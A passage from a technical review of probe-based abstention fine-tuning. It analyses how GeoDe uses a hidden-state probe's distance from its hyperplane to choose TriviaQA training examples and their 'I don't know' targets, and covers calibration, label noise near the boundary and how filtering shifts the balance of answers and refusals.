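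A probe could also pick up how confident the model is going to sound. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the hidden states at the end of the question that controls how much doubt the answer expresses. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between expressed doubt and disagreement among repeated answers was 0.59 on TriviaQA but only 0.05 on PopQA, another set of factual questions. A probe that relied on this direction might score well on TriviaQA and fail on other datasets.

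### Training a model to refuse associated errors

Cheang and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could teach LLaMA to refuse the questions it got wrong. They trained one version on 1,000 unassociated errors and another on 1,000 associated errors, with refusals as the targets for both sets. Each version also trained on 1,000 correct answers, which they left unchanged. They then tested each version on 200 new questions of each type.

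| Trained to refuse | Refused unassociated errors | Refused associated errors | Refused correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated errors | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated errors | 23.5% | 33% | not stated in the text |

The first version refused questions with associated errors about as often as questions it had answered correctly. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate only to 33%.

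For a distance filter, this means that some wrong answers can lie far inside the "known" side. If the probe's scores for each type of answer were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.93 would mean that about 2% of unassociated errors score higher than the typical correct answer. With an AUROC of 0.69, about 24% of associated errors would. The filter would keep these questions, and GeoDe would then train the model to give the reference answer as though the model already knew it.

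Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors in this experiment. The share rose to about 29% for well-known subjects, where 14% of responses were associated errors and 34% were other errors. Trivia questions tend to be about well-known subjects, so the higher figure may be closer to the one that applies to GeoDe.

TriviaQA supplies reference answers, so grading one answer to each question that the filter keeps as "known" would catch most of these mislabelled examples before they reach the fine-tuning set. It would not teach the model to refuse similar questions, which the 33% result suggests is hard even with correct labels.

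### Checks to run before using a probe

The most basic check is the AUROC on questions that were not used to train the probe or to choose its layer and penalty. Alkiek and colleagues use separate sets to fit the probe, to calibrate it and set thresholds, and to report results. If the AUROC is much higher on the training questions than on the test questions, the probe is overfitting and the penalty needs to be stronger.

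Calibration should be checked separately because the filter depends on where the hyperplane is. A common measure, the expected calibration error, groups questions by the probe's predicted probability and averages the gap between each group's mean prediction and its actual share of correct answers, giving larger groups more weight. For probes that predict failures in reasoning, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.014 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.024 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Rescaling the probabilities brought both to about 0.01.

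A well-calibrated probe can become miscalibrated when the share of known questions changes. Some training options also shift the hyperplane on purpose. Rathmayr and colleagues, for instance, weighted their two classes as if each made up half of the examples. With a model that knows 70% of the questions, this weighting would put an otherwise well-calibrated probe's hyperplane where the chance of a correct answer is 70%, not 50%. The filter would then discard many questions that the model usually gets right and keep some that it gets right half the time.

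Alkiek and colleagues correct their probabilities with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. The corrected probabilities take only a few distinct values, which leaves many questions tied. For a filter, it would be better to use the corrected probabilities to find the score where the probability is one half, and the original scores to rank the questions.

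Testing the probe on a second dataset shows whether it has learned something specific to the first. The second dataset should resemble the questions that the fine-tuned model will face. Both the probe's ranking and the position of its hyperplane need checking, as the city questions illustrate. For GeoDe's TriviaQA filter, poor transfer to mathematics would be a reason not to use the same probe on mathematics questions, but not a reason to reject it for TriviaQA.

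The most revealing check is to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the question's text. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues embedded each question with an OpenAI text-embedding model and trained decision trees on the embeddings to predict whether each language model would answer correctly. On TriviaQA, the trees reached AUROCs of 0.834 to 0.898 and beat the hidden-state probe for all six models, by 0.027 to 0.112. These figures are in an appendix. The main text compares the probe with a weaker text classifier, which transferred better to other datasets but still beat the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models.

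On the three other factual collections, the hidden-state probes did better than the decision trees, whose AUROCs fell to between 0.50 and 0.67. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that hidden states contain something beyond the wording of the question. But GeoDe trains and applies its probe on the same dataset, and in that setting the text classifier did better. A well-tuned logistic regression probe might match the text classifier, since *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* reports an average AUROC of 0.868 for such probes across its models and datasets. GeoDe doesn't include a text-only comparison, though, so its results can't show that the filter needs hidden states.

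Other comparisons suggest that using hidden states improves prediction modestly. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* reports AUROCs of 0.814 for the probe and 0.778 for the best text-only classifier in the smaller model. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, against 0.657 for prompt length. This margin is larger, but prompt length is a much weaker baseline than a classifier trained on the full text.

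For factual questions, the popularity of the subject is an equally important baseline, because page views alone detected unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87. Comparing known and unknown questions only within groups of similarly popular subjects can control for popularity. If the AUROC drops to near 0.5 within the groups, the probe has mostly learned which subjects are famous. The wrong answers with the highest scores are also worth reading. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did this for Mistral 7B, they found that the model had given the birth year of A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*, as 1892 instead of 1882.

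## Why labels near the probe's boundary are unreliable

The closer a question lies to the probe's hyperplane, the more often the probe's label differs from the graded answer. If the probe is calibrated, this follows from the formula for logistic regression. The cause of the mismatch is harder to find, and it matters because some of these questions have no reliable label, while others have one that the probe gets wrong.

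### From distance to disagreement

The probe's probability is σ(w·x + b), and the signed distance is d = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖. Combining the two gives

p(known) = σ(‖w‖d).

Take questions at some distance d on the "known" side. If the probe is calibrated, a share σ(‖w‖d) of them have the label "known", and the remaining 1 − σ(‖w‖d) have the label "unknown", which contradicts the probe. The "unknown" side works the same way, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). On either side, then,

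disagreement rate = 1 − σ(‖w‖·|d|) = 1 / (1 + e^(‖w‖·|d|)).

| Distance from the hyperplane | Disagreement if ‖w‖ = 1 | Disagreement if ‖w‖ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 43.8% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.06% |

A distance of 1 means something quite different for these two probes, so distances from different probes can be compared only after multiplying each by its probe's ‖w‖.

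For one question put to Qwen3-8B, "Where did the Latin language originate from?", An and colleagues report a probe output of 0.605. This means ‖w‖d was about 0.43, and a calibrated probe would disagree with the labels of about 40% of such questions. When they added a passage containing the correct answer, the output fell to 0.456, on the "unknown" side. A second, distracting passage raised it to 0.721, and the model then answered wrongly. A question near the hyperplane can therefore change sides when the prompt changes.

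The derivation assumes calibration, but logistic regression tends to be overconfident when each example has many features. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) proves this for logistic regression without a penalty, even when the data follow the logistic formula exactly and there are more examples than weights. The calibration error grows roughly in proportion to the ratio of weights to examples. For GeoDe's probe on Llama3-8B, that ratio is 4,096 to 10,000, or about 0.4. The L2 penalty works against overconfidence, but An and colleagues don't report their probe's calibration.

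Overconfidence does more harm far from the hyperplane than near it, and the filter keeps the distant questions. If ‖w‖ is twice as large as it should be, the true disagreement rate is 48.8% where the formula gives 47.5%, a negligible difference, but 18% where the formula gives 4.7%.

Grading errors can also move the hyperplane. Let η be the true share of correct answers among questions with a given hidden state, ρ₋ the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and ρ₊ the share of right answers that it rejects. The share labelled "known" is then

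(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)η + ρ₋,

a formula that Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, use to correct such shifts. If a lenient grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects no right ones, half the questions get the label "known" where η is only 0.44. The probe's hyperplane will sit there too, and the filter will discard questions around 44% instead of 50%. If the grader makes both kinds of error at the same rate, the hyperplane stays where it was.

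### Unstable questions and unseparated questions

Suppose 1,024 questions lie exactly on a calibrated probe's hyperplane. Someone grades one answer to each, and half are correct. This could happen for two different reasons.

The model might answer each question near the probe's boundary correctly half the time. The labels for these questions would then be random, and repeating the labelling would change about half of them.

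Alternatively, the model might always answer 512 of the questions correctly and the other 512 incorrectly, but the probe cannot separate the two groups using their hidden states. Every label is then sound and would be the same on a second try. These are unseparated questions, and the weakness is in the probe.

With one answer per question, the two situations look identical. Ten sampled answers per question distinguish them immediately.

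| Correct answers out of ten | Unstable questions (expected) | Unseparated questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 512 |
| 1 to 3 | 175 | 0 |
| 4 to 6 | 672 | 0 |
| 7 to 9 | 175 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 512 |

A rule such as R-Tuning-01, which keeps only questions with unanimous results, keeps all 1,024 unseparated questions but only two (about 0.2%) of the unstable ones. A distance filter discards every question in both groups.

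Even two answers per question would show roughly how many near-boundary questions are unstable and how many are unseparated. Two answers to an unstable question get different grades half the time, so if 15% of near-boundary questions received different grades, about 30% would be unstable, assuming that the rest are unseparated and always get the same grade. Four hundred questions would be enough to estimate the 15% to within about four percentage points. GeoDe's greedy decoding would repeat the first answer, so the answers would have to be sampled, or the worked examples in the prompt changed.

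An unstable question has no correct label, and whether the model should attempt it depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a refusal. Grading one answer to an unseparated question would give its correct label. But GeoDe uses the probe to label its fine-tuning questions, so about half of the unseparated questions closest to the hyperplane would get the wrong label. Filtering out those questions removes errors that the probe introduced.

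*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) formalizes the distinction between being right on average and being right about individuals. In its example, a calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 60% to a group of people. Exactly 60% of them have cancer, but the group might consist of one subgroup in which everyone has it and another in which only 20% do. The estimate would then be too low for the first subgroup and too high for the second.

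A classifier's expected error has three parts. Calibration loss comes from predicted probabilities that are wrong on average. Grouping loss comes from giving the same probability to cases whose true probabilities differ. Irreducible loss comes from randomness that no classifier could predict. At a predicted probability of one half, a calibrated probe has a Brier score of 0.25 on both unstable and unseparated questions. That score is entirely irreducible loss for unstable questions and entirely grouping loss for unseparated ones.

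Perez-Lebel and colleagues also show how to find a lower bound on the grouping loss without repeated labels. They divide cases with similar scores into regions and compare the actual rates between regions. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same idea to language models' confidence in their answers. For a probe, one could divide the near-boundary questions by the popularity of their subject. If the model answered 70% of those about famous people correctly and 30% of those about obscure people, the probe would be missing information that could have improved its scores. If the rates were the same, dividing the questions another way might still reveal a difference.

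What counts as irreducible also depends on which hidden state the probe reads. Suppose a model answers the same question twice, once correctly and once incorrectly. A probe that reads a question token must give both attempts the same score, but one that reads an answer token might distinguish them. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) finds something like this in written-out solutions. Hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to a measure of question difficulty when comparing different questions, but they still separated correct from incorrect attempts at the same question. GeoDe's answer-token version could therefore place two attempts at an unstable question on opposite sides of the hyperplane. That would help judge the answers, but it would not make the question more suitable for teaching a model when to refuse.

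### GeoDe's ten bins

An and colleagues' main evidence about the gray zone is a plot of probe performance against distance from the hyperplane. For both Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, they sorted the TriviaQA training questions by this distance, divided them into ten equal-sized bins, and measured the probe's AUROC and F1 score (another measure of classification performance) in each bin. In the nearest bin, the AUROC was below 0.6, close to chance, and it rose with distance.

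They conclude that closeness to the hyperplane is "a primary source of aleatoric noise". Aleatoric noise is randomness in the outcome itself, so they are claiming that the questions are unstable. The plot doesn't support this, because a perfectly calibrated probe would produce much the same pattern whatever caused the disagreement.

If a calibrated probe's probabilities in the bin nearest the boundary are spread evenly between 0.35 and 0.65, the AUROC within that bin is 0.60. Because the probabilities are symmetric around 0.5, the AUROC equals 0.5 plus the average difference between the probabilities of two randomly chosen questions in the bin. For an even spread, that average is a third of the interval's length, or 0.1.

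The same rule gives the AUROC for every bin of a calibrated probe whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Bin | Probabilities on the "known" side | Expected AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest) | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 10 (farthest) | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.98 |

(Each bin also contains the matching range on the "unknown" side, such as 0.45 to 0.50 for the nearest bin.)

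The AUROC is low in the nearest bin largely because the questions were grouped by distance from the boundary. Questions in that bin have nearly equal scores, so any probe would rank them poorly. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the model would give the same answer again. The plot shows only that the probe's distances carry information, since a useless probe would have an AUROC near 0.5 in every bin.

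Training a different classifier on only the questions in the nearest bin would be more informative. If the questions were all unstable, with a 50% chance of a correct answer, no classifier given only the question could exceed an AUROC of 0.5 on new examples. An AUROC of 0.8 would show that many of the labels were predictable. An and colleagues don't report such a test, or repeated answers for the questions in each bin. But Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' text classifier outperformed their hidden-state probe on TriviaQA for all six models, so probes of this kind miss some predictable labels.

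### Which kind is more common?

Some questions are certainly unseparated. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly by greedy decoding and sampled 15 more answers to each at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the first answer. They then trained probes (small neural networks, in this case) to distinguish correct answers from either self-consistent errors or the remaining errors, using equal numbers of each type of error. The table shows the AUROCs on TriviaQA.

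| Model | Other errors | Self-consistent errors | Self-consistent errors, with a second model's hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The "unknown" label on a self-consistent error is about as reproducible as a label can be, yet the probes confused these errors with correct answers more often than they did other errors. For the last column, Tan and colleagues gave a second model the question and the first model's answer, then combined the scores of a probe on each model. The improvement shows that part of the confusion came from information that the first model's hidden states lacked or that the probe failed to find in them, since a second model couldn't help predict random labels.

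"Self-consistent" is slightly looser than "always wrong", because a model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time would still pass the test 46% of the time. These results don't show how far self-consistent errors lie from the hyperplane. Some probably lie well inside the "known" side, as many of the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues found do, and a distance filter would keep them.

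A rough calculation for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA suggests that at most about half of the questions near the probe's boundary are unstable. The probe that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained for this model had an AUROC of 0.804. A calibrated probe with evenly spread probabilities would have an AUROC of 0.833 and would give 20% of the questions a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A slightly weaker probe would put about as many in that range. If all of these questions were unstable, with a 50% chance of a correct answer, CASAL's rule of discarding questions with four to six correct answers out of ten would remove about two thirds of them, or 13% of the whole collection. But Yang and colleagues' figures imply that the rule removed only about 7%, and some of those questions may not have been near the boundary.

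This calculation combines two studies that used different prompts and graders, and its assumption about the spread of probabilities is approximate. It also counts a question as stable if the model answers consistently under one prompt. Gekhman and colleagues also varied the worked examples, and more of the near-boundary questions would probably be unstable by that stricter standard.

Self-consistent errors may make up a larger share of the errors in larger models. On SciQ, Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

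### Static conflict

Zhu and colleagues described a similar problem in 2024, before GeoDe, without using a probe. Their method, CRaFT, is meant to reduce what they call static conflict, where two questions have nearly the same hidden state but opposite targets. They expect a model trained on such pairs to confuse known questions with unknown ones and refuse both.

Some of the evidence comes from t-SNE plots, which arrange high-dimensional vectors on a flat page while keeping neighbours together where possible. For LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the known and unknown questions overlapped heavily. Plots for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and for TriviaQA also showed overlap. The plots are only suggestive, because points can overlap on a page even when a hyperplane separates them in 4,096 dimensions.

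Zhu and colleagues also propose a numerical measure, the Conflict Rate for Similar Samples. For each unknown question, they compute the cosine similarity between its final-layer hidden state and that of every known question. Cosine similarity is the product r·r′ divided by the lengths of the two vectors, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction. If the highest of these similarities exceeds a threshold, the unknown question counts as conflicting:

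conflict rate = (number of unknown questions i with max over known questions j of cos(rᵢ, rⱼ) > 0.97) / (number of unknown questions).

If three unknown questions have highest similarities of 0.99, 0.975 and 0.90, the conflict rate is two thirds. Zhu and colleagues report a substantial rate at this threshold across their models and datasets. The rate fell when they also selected questions by how certain the model was of its answer, and CRaFT as a whole improved their combined score for accuracy and refusal.

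Two hidden states with a cosine similarity of 0.97 are 14 degrees apart. If they have equal length, the distance between them is about a quarter of that length, which may leave plenty of room for a hyperplane between them. It would help to know how similar randomly chosen questions are in the same model, because 0.97 isn't very remarkable if most pairs score above 0.9.

The conflict rate also depends on the number of known questions, because an unknown question counts as conflicting if even one known question is similar enough to it. Suppose each known question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being that similar. About 63% of unknown questions would then count as conflicting if the collection had 10,000 known questions, but only about 10% if it had 1,000. Discarding known questions at random would therefore lower the conflict rate without improving the labels, so a fair comparison of two filters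 needs the same number of known questions in each.

There is a simple connection between static conflict and the probe's hyperplane. The signed distances of two hidden states can't differ by more than the distance between the hidden states themselves:

|d(x) − d(x′)| ≤ ‖x − x′‖.

If two questions with opposite labels have very similar hidden states, either the hyperplane runs between them and both are near the boundary, or the probe puts them on the same side and contradicts one of the labels. If they are on the same side, they may be far from the hyperplane, so a distance filter would keep both, but they would still count toward the conflict rate.

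Static conflict involves unstable questions, whose labels can flip when the hidden state changes slightly. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, a tiny change in the hidden state can switch the greedy answer from one to the other. A threshold on repeated answers can also make labels jump. If the threshold is 50%, questions that the model answers correctly 49% and 51% of the time get opposite labels. Zhu and colleagues are mistaken when they explain static conflict by arguing that the probability of the correct token can itself jump abruptly. The softmax function, which turns the model's output scores into token probabilities, is smooth, and they derive its gradient in the same appendix.

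Static conflict can also arise between stable questions. Two questions about obscure rivers might have similar hidden states, so the model confidently answers "Brazil" to both. If only one of the rivers is in Brazil, the questions get opposite labels every time. The conflict rate includes both types of pair, and we would again need repeated answers to tell which is more common.

### What opposite targets do to fine-tuning

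An and colleagues say that examples near the probe's boundary produce "contradictory gradients" that blur the line between known and unknown questions. They don't report measuring these gradients, but a simplified calculation illustrates the claim.

Suppose that several questions share exactly the same hidden state, and let r be the probability that the model begins a refusal. Write r as σ(z), where z is a score that training adjusts. An example with a refusal as its target has a loss of −ln r, and its gradient with respect to z is r − 1, which pushes z up. An example with an answer as its target has a loss of at least −ln(1 − r), and the gradient of this part is r, which pushes z down. When r is 0.5, the two pushes are equal and opposite. With k refusals and m answers among the targets, they balance at

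r = k / (k + m).

The model therefore learns the share of refusals in the training data. For questions it can't tell apart, that share is the correct probability of refusal, so contradictory gradients aren't harmful in themselves. Greedy decoding causes the harm by turning this probability into a decision. If 11 of 20 such questions have refusals as targets, r settles at 0.55 and the model refuses all 20, including the nine it was trained to answer.

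Greedy decoding can also produce a refusal when most of the targets are answers, because every refusal starts with the same token while the answers start with many different ones. If eight of the 20 targets are refusals, r is 0.4, and the remaining 0.6 is divided among the first tokens of the answers. If none of these tokens reaches 0.4, the model still refuses. This would help to explain why noisy labels lead to over-refusal so often.

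Fine-tuning can also change the hidden states. Two questions that look alike in the original model's final layer may still differ in earlier layers, and training can amplify the difference. If unseparated questions have correctly graded labels, their conflicting targets might even teach the model a distinction it didn't use before. Unstable questions don't have this benefit because labels based on a single answer contain no consistent pattern to learn, though the model can still memorise those labels.

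Labels can also go out of date during training, which Zhu and colleagues call dynamic conflict. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on a small set of questions it already answered well and then retested it on the rest. On MMLU, the probability of the correct answer rose for 69% of the questions where it had started below one half. They counted any rise, however small, so random drift alone would give about 50%. On TriviaQA, where they counted correct answers out of ten, the share was 12% after training on 1,000 questions and 23% after training on 8,000. Some of these questions would become answerable while their targets were still "I don't know", and they need not have started close to the hyperplane.

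### How much data lies near the boundary

The harm from near-boundary labels depends on how many there are. Statisticians describe this with a margin condition, which limits how much of the data can lie close to an even chance. Let η(x) be the true probability that a case with features x has the label 1. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, state the condition as

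P(0 < |η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α for every t > 0,

where C is a positive constant. The exponent α controls how quickly the data thin out towards one half. When α is zero, the condition allows any amount of data near one half. As α grows, less and less data can lie there, and in the extreme case there is an empty gap around one half.

If C is 2^α, the limit becomes (2t)^α. To show the effect of α, the table lists the largest share of the data that could then lie within a given range.

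| Range of η | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 45% | 20% | 4% |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | 55% | 30% | 9% |

Evenly spread probabilities correspond to the middle column.

Audibert and Tsybakov show that with a larger α, a classifier approaches the best possible error rate faster as examples are added. If the error in estimating η shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, quadrupling the examples halves the excess error when α is 0, quarters it when α is 1, and divides it by eight when α is 2.

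Their proof relies on mistakes near one half being easy to make but adding little to the chance of error. If η is 0.51, choosing the wrong side raises that chance only from 49% to 51%. The condition can leave out cases where η is exactly one half because either choice is then equally good. On questions near its boundary, a probe therefore makes many errors that no better-placed hyperplane could avoid.

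*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) studies boundary-consistent noise, in which labels are more likely to be wrong closer to the dividing surface. It considers this reasonable for human annotators, who make more mistakes on harder cases. GeoDe depends on a similar assumption. *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise* (2021) uses a looser noise model that allows any amount of noise in a wide band around the boundary and requires only that the highest possible noise rate declines outside it. Neither noise model fits a grader that rejects correct answers because of their format, since these errors can occur far from the hyperplane, on questions the language model knows well.

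A margin condition doesn't by itself justify discarding the ambiguous cases. Zhu, Zhang and Ren, who adopt one in their work on diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays, call doing so "generally suboptimal". They start with a large set of X-rays whose labels are unreliable and a small set that experts have checked. They assign firm labels only where the estimated probability is far enough from the cut-off to allow for estimation error. For the rest, they either ask experts or assign labels at random according to the estimated probability, redrawing the random labels in each pass through the data. The ambiguous region shrinks as the estimates improve, and it shrinks faster when α is larger.

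In abstention fine-tuning, grading the model's answers takes the place of asking an expert. This means grading one answer when the probe can't separate whether the model knows the answer or not, and several when the model's answers to the question are unstable.

The margin condition can also describe two different quantities here. One is the share of questions that the model answers correctly about half the time, which depends on the model and the prompt. The other is the share of questions to which the probe assigns a probability near one half. The second share can be much larger than the first, and choosing a better layer, tuning the penalty better or using a second model's hidden states could reduce it without changing the model's answers.

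## Selecting the examples and fine-tuning on them

GeoDe keeps only the 25% of questions that lie farthest from the hyperplane and fine-tunes the model on them. An and colleagues give only a brief description of the details that determine which questions are kept and how the model learns to respond to each one.

### The procedure

These steps are for the version of GeoDe that uses the hidden state at the end of the question.

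1. Set aside 10,000 of TriviaQA's 87,622 training questions. Have the model answer each one by greedy decoding, and grade the answers with a judge model.
2. Run the same 10,000 questions through the model, store the final-layer hidden state at each question's last token, and fit a logistic regression probe with an L2 penalty to the grades.
3. Compute the signed distance d from the probe's hyperplane for each of the other 77,622 questions.
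4. Sort these questions by |d| and keep the top 25%, about 19,400.
5. If d is positive, make the reference answer the target. If d is negative, make the target "I don't know".
6. Fine-tune the original model on these examples for 3 epochs (passes through the data), with a learning rate of 1e-5 and a batch size of 16.

In the version that uses the answer token, the model reads each question together with its own greedy answer in steps 2 and 3.

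Step 6 updates the weights about 3,640 times. The training prompt tells the model to answer briefly and to say "I don't know" if it doesn't know, and the loss counts only the target tokens. An and colleagues trained the model with AdamW, a standard optimiser, on four 48-gigabyte Nvidia L40 GPUs and averaged their results over three random seeds.

The paper uses grid search, trying combinations of training settings and keeping the best, but doesn't report which questions it used to compare them. Its final TriviaQA results come from the validation questions, so anyone repeating the work should hold out some training questions for comparing settings. The paper also doesn't report whether training updated all of the model's weights or only a small added set.

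The prompts also seem to differ between steps. The model answers questions after a few worked examples, the probe uses the hidden state of the bare question, and the fine-tuning prompt adds an instruction. Extra text in the prompt can move a question's hidden state across the hyperplane, as it did with the question about Latin, so using one prompt throughout would be safer.

### Two slips in the printed algorithm

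The steps above correct two slips that also appear in the version An and colleagues published in July 2026. The first is the stray pair of absolute-value bars in the distance formula, noted earlier. With the bars in place, no question would get "I don't know" as its target, and the model would learn to answer everything. The target should depend on the signed distance, with the absolute value used only for ranking.

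The second slip is in the cut-off. The algorithm sets it at the "X%-th quantile" of the distances and keeps every question beyond it. With X at 25, this would keep the farthest 75% of the questions, about 58,200. An and colleagues clearly mean the top 25%, since they describe their farthest group as the range from 75% to 100%. Keeping the top X% requires the (100 − X)th percentile, which is the same cut-off only when X is 50.

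### What the filter keeps

We can roughly estimate what the filter does from Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the TriviaQA training questions, which is 54.93%, and a few assumptions about the probe. An and colleagues don't report their probe's overall AUROC, so we assume it is 0.80, about what Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 8B. We also assume that the probe is calibrated and that its scores w·x + b are normally distributed for both known and unknown questions, with the same spread.

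Under these assumptions, an AUROC of 0.80 puts the two groups' average scores 1.19 standard deviations apart. For the scores to be calibrated, they must average 0.91 for known questions and −0.51 for unknown ones, with a standard deviation of 1.19 in each group. The 25% of questions farthest from zero are those with scores above 1.64 or below −1.64.

A score of 1.64 corresponds to a probability of 0.84, so the filter discards every question to which the probe assigns a probability between 0.16 and 0.84. At this setting, the "gray zone" that GeoDe removes includes many questions with probabilities far from 0.5.

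Under the same assumptions, the probe's label contradicts the model's graded answer for 27% of all questions but only 10% of the retained ones. With a weaker probe (AUROC 0.76), about 14% of the retained labels would contradict the graded answers.

### Whose label decides the target?

GeoDe chooses each example's training target by which side of the probe's hyperplane the example falls on, so the probe's mistakes carry over into the targets. The model learns to refuse some questions it got right and to give the reference answer to some it got wrong. The second kind of mistake can encourage hallucination, because it trains the model on unfamiliar facts.

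One alternative is to use the distance only to choose questions and to take the target from the graded answer, as R-Tuning does. Another is to keep a question only if the probe and the grade agree. The table shows the result of applying each of the three rules to the 19,400 retained questions in the Qwen3-8B example.

| Probe's label | Graded answer | Questions | Probe decides (GeoDe) | Grade decides | Both must agree |
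|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Right | 11,500 | Reference answer | Reference answer | Reference answer |
| Known | Wrong | 1,200 | Reference answer | "I don't know" | Discard |
| Unknown | Right | 700 | "I don't know" | Reference answer | Discard |
| Unknown | Wrong | 6,000 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

An and colleagues argue for trusting the probe because some answers pass by lucky guessing and others fail only because of their format, and the probe may avoid both problems. But most of the 1,900 disagreements are probably not grading errors. If the judge misgrades 3% of the answers, its mistakes can account for at most about a third of the disagreements.

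Using the grade to decide means generating and grading about 19,400 more answers, a quarter of the number needed to grade the whole pool. The answer-token version has already generated them, so only the grading remains. This rule gives confidently wrong answers the right target, but those examples may be hard to learn from. When Cheang and colleagues included associated errors in a classifier's training data, its AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8. The same mixture might also hurt fine-tuning, though they didn't test that.

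Requiring agreement seems the best default. It takes the same amount of grading and loses about 10% of the retained questions, which the next-farthest ones could replace. The model would never be trained to refuse questions it answers confidently but wrongly, but Cheang and colleagues had little success training such refusals directly. An and colleagues don't compare the three rules, so this recommendation is based on reasoning about the labels, not on a measured improvement.

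Another option is to train on the model's own answer instead of the reference answer when the grade is "right". *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (Newman, Ravichander et al., 2025) reports that models became more factual after training on their own text than after training on reference text. For biographies written by Mistral 7B, 76.6% of claims were correct after training on the model's own text and 66.9% after training on Wikipedia text, with a probe filtering the claims in both cases. The benefit would probably be small for trivia, because the answers are so short that a correct one usually differs from the reference only in wording.

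### Probe-Tuning

An and colleagues include a baseline, Probe-Tuning, that also labels questions with a probe but doesn't discard those close to the hyperplane. It works like R-Tuning on a random set of questions, except that the probe's label replaces the graded one. Comparing Probe-Tuning with GeoDe is meant to show the effect of the distance filter, and comparing it with R-Tuning shows the effect of replacing graded labels with the probe's.

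An and colleagues credit Probe-Tuning to Newman and colleagues, but they adapted the method. Newman and colleagues worked with long texts (biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms). They split each text into single claims, deleted those that a probe on a middle layer classified as unsupported, and had another model rejoin the rest. They used a refusal as the training target only when no claims remained. These results support using a probe to choose training data, but Newman and colleagues didn't test labelling whole questions as known or unknown.

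### How filtering changes the balance of answers and refusals

Labelling 19,400 randomly chosen questions by Qwen3-8B's graded answers would give about 10,660 reference answers and 8,740 refusals as targets. In the example above, GeoDe's filter instead gives about 12,700 reference answers and 6,700 refusals. Filtering therefore has the unintended side effect of raising the share of answers from 55% to 66%.

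This happens because more than half of the questions are known. A calibrated probe therefore adds ln(0.5493/0.4507), or about 0.20, to every score, so more known questions pass the cut-off for "known" and fewer unknown questions pass the cut-off for "unknown". For Llama3-8B-Instruct, which answers 66.17% of the training questions correctly, the shift is 0.67 and the effect is much larger.

| Share of targets that are answers | Qwen3-8B | Llama3-8B-Instruct |
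|---|---|---|
| Every question, labelled by grade | 55% | 66% |
| Every question, labelled by the probe | 58% | 75% |
| Farthest 25%, labelled by the probe | 66% | 92% |

The last two rows are estimates, and a real probe could behave differently. Cheang and colleagues found that in LLaMA-3-8B's later layers, the hidden states of unassociated errors were more similar to one another than those of correct answers, with average cosine similarities of about 0.5 and 0.2. The two groups may therefore be spread differently around the hyperplane, which could strengthen or reverse the shift. In an extreme case, one of Newman and colleagues' probes, for Llama-2-7B-Chat, rejected every claim in the Wikipedia biographies and left nothing to train on.

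The balance also changes with the retained fraction. Under the same assumptions for Qwen3-8B, answers would make up 70% of the targets if X were 6.25%. Varying X can therefore change the amount of data, the share of wrong labels and the balance at the same time.

An and colleagues fixed the training set at 20,000 examples, close to the 19,400 that the filter keeps, and varied the share with answers as targets from 20% to 80%. As that share rose, the fine-tuned model answered a larger share of all test questions correctly, but also a larger share incorrectly, so it must have been refusing less. The effect was strong on TriviaQA and SciQ and weaker on Natural Questions and SimpleQA, where the original models get most questions wrong.

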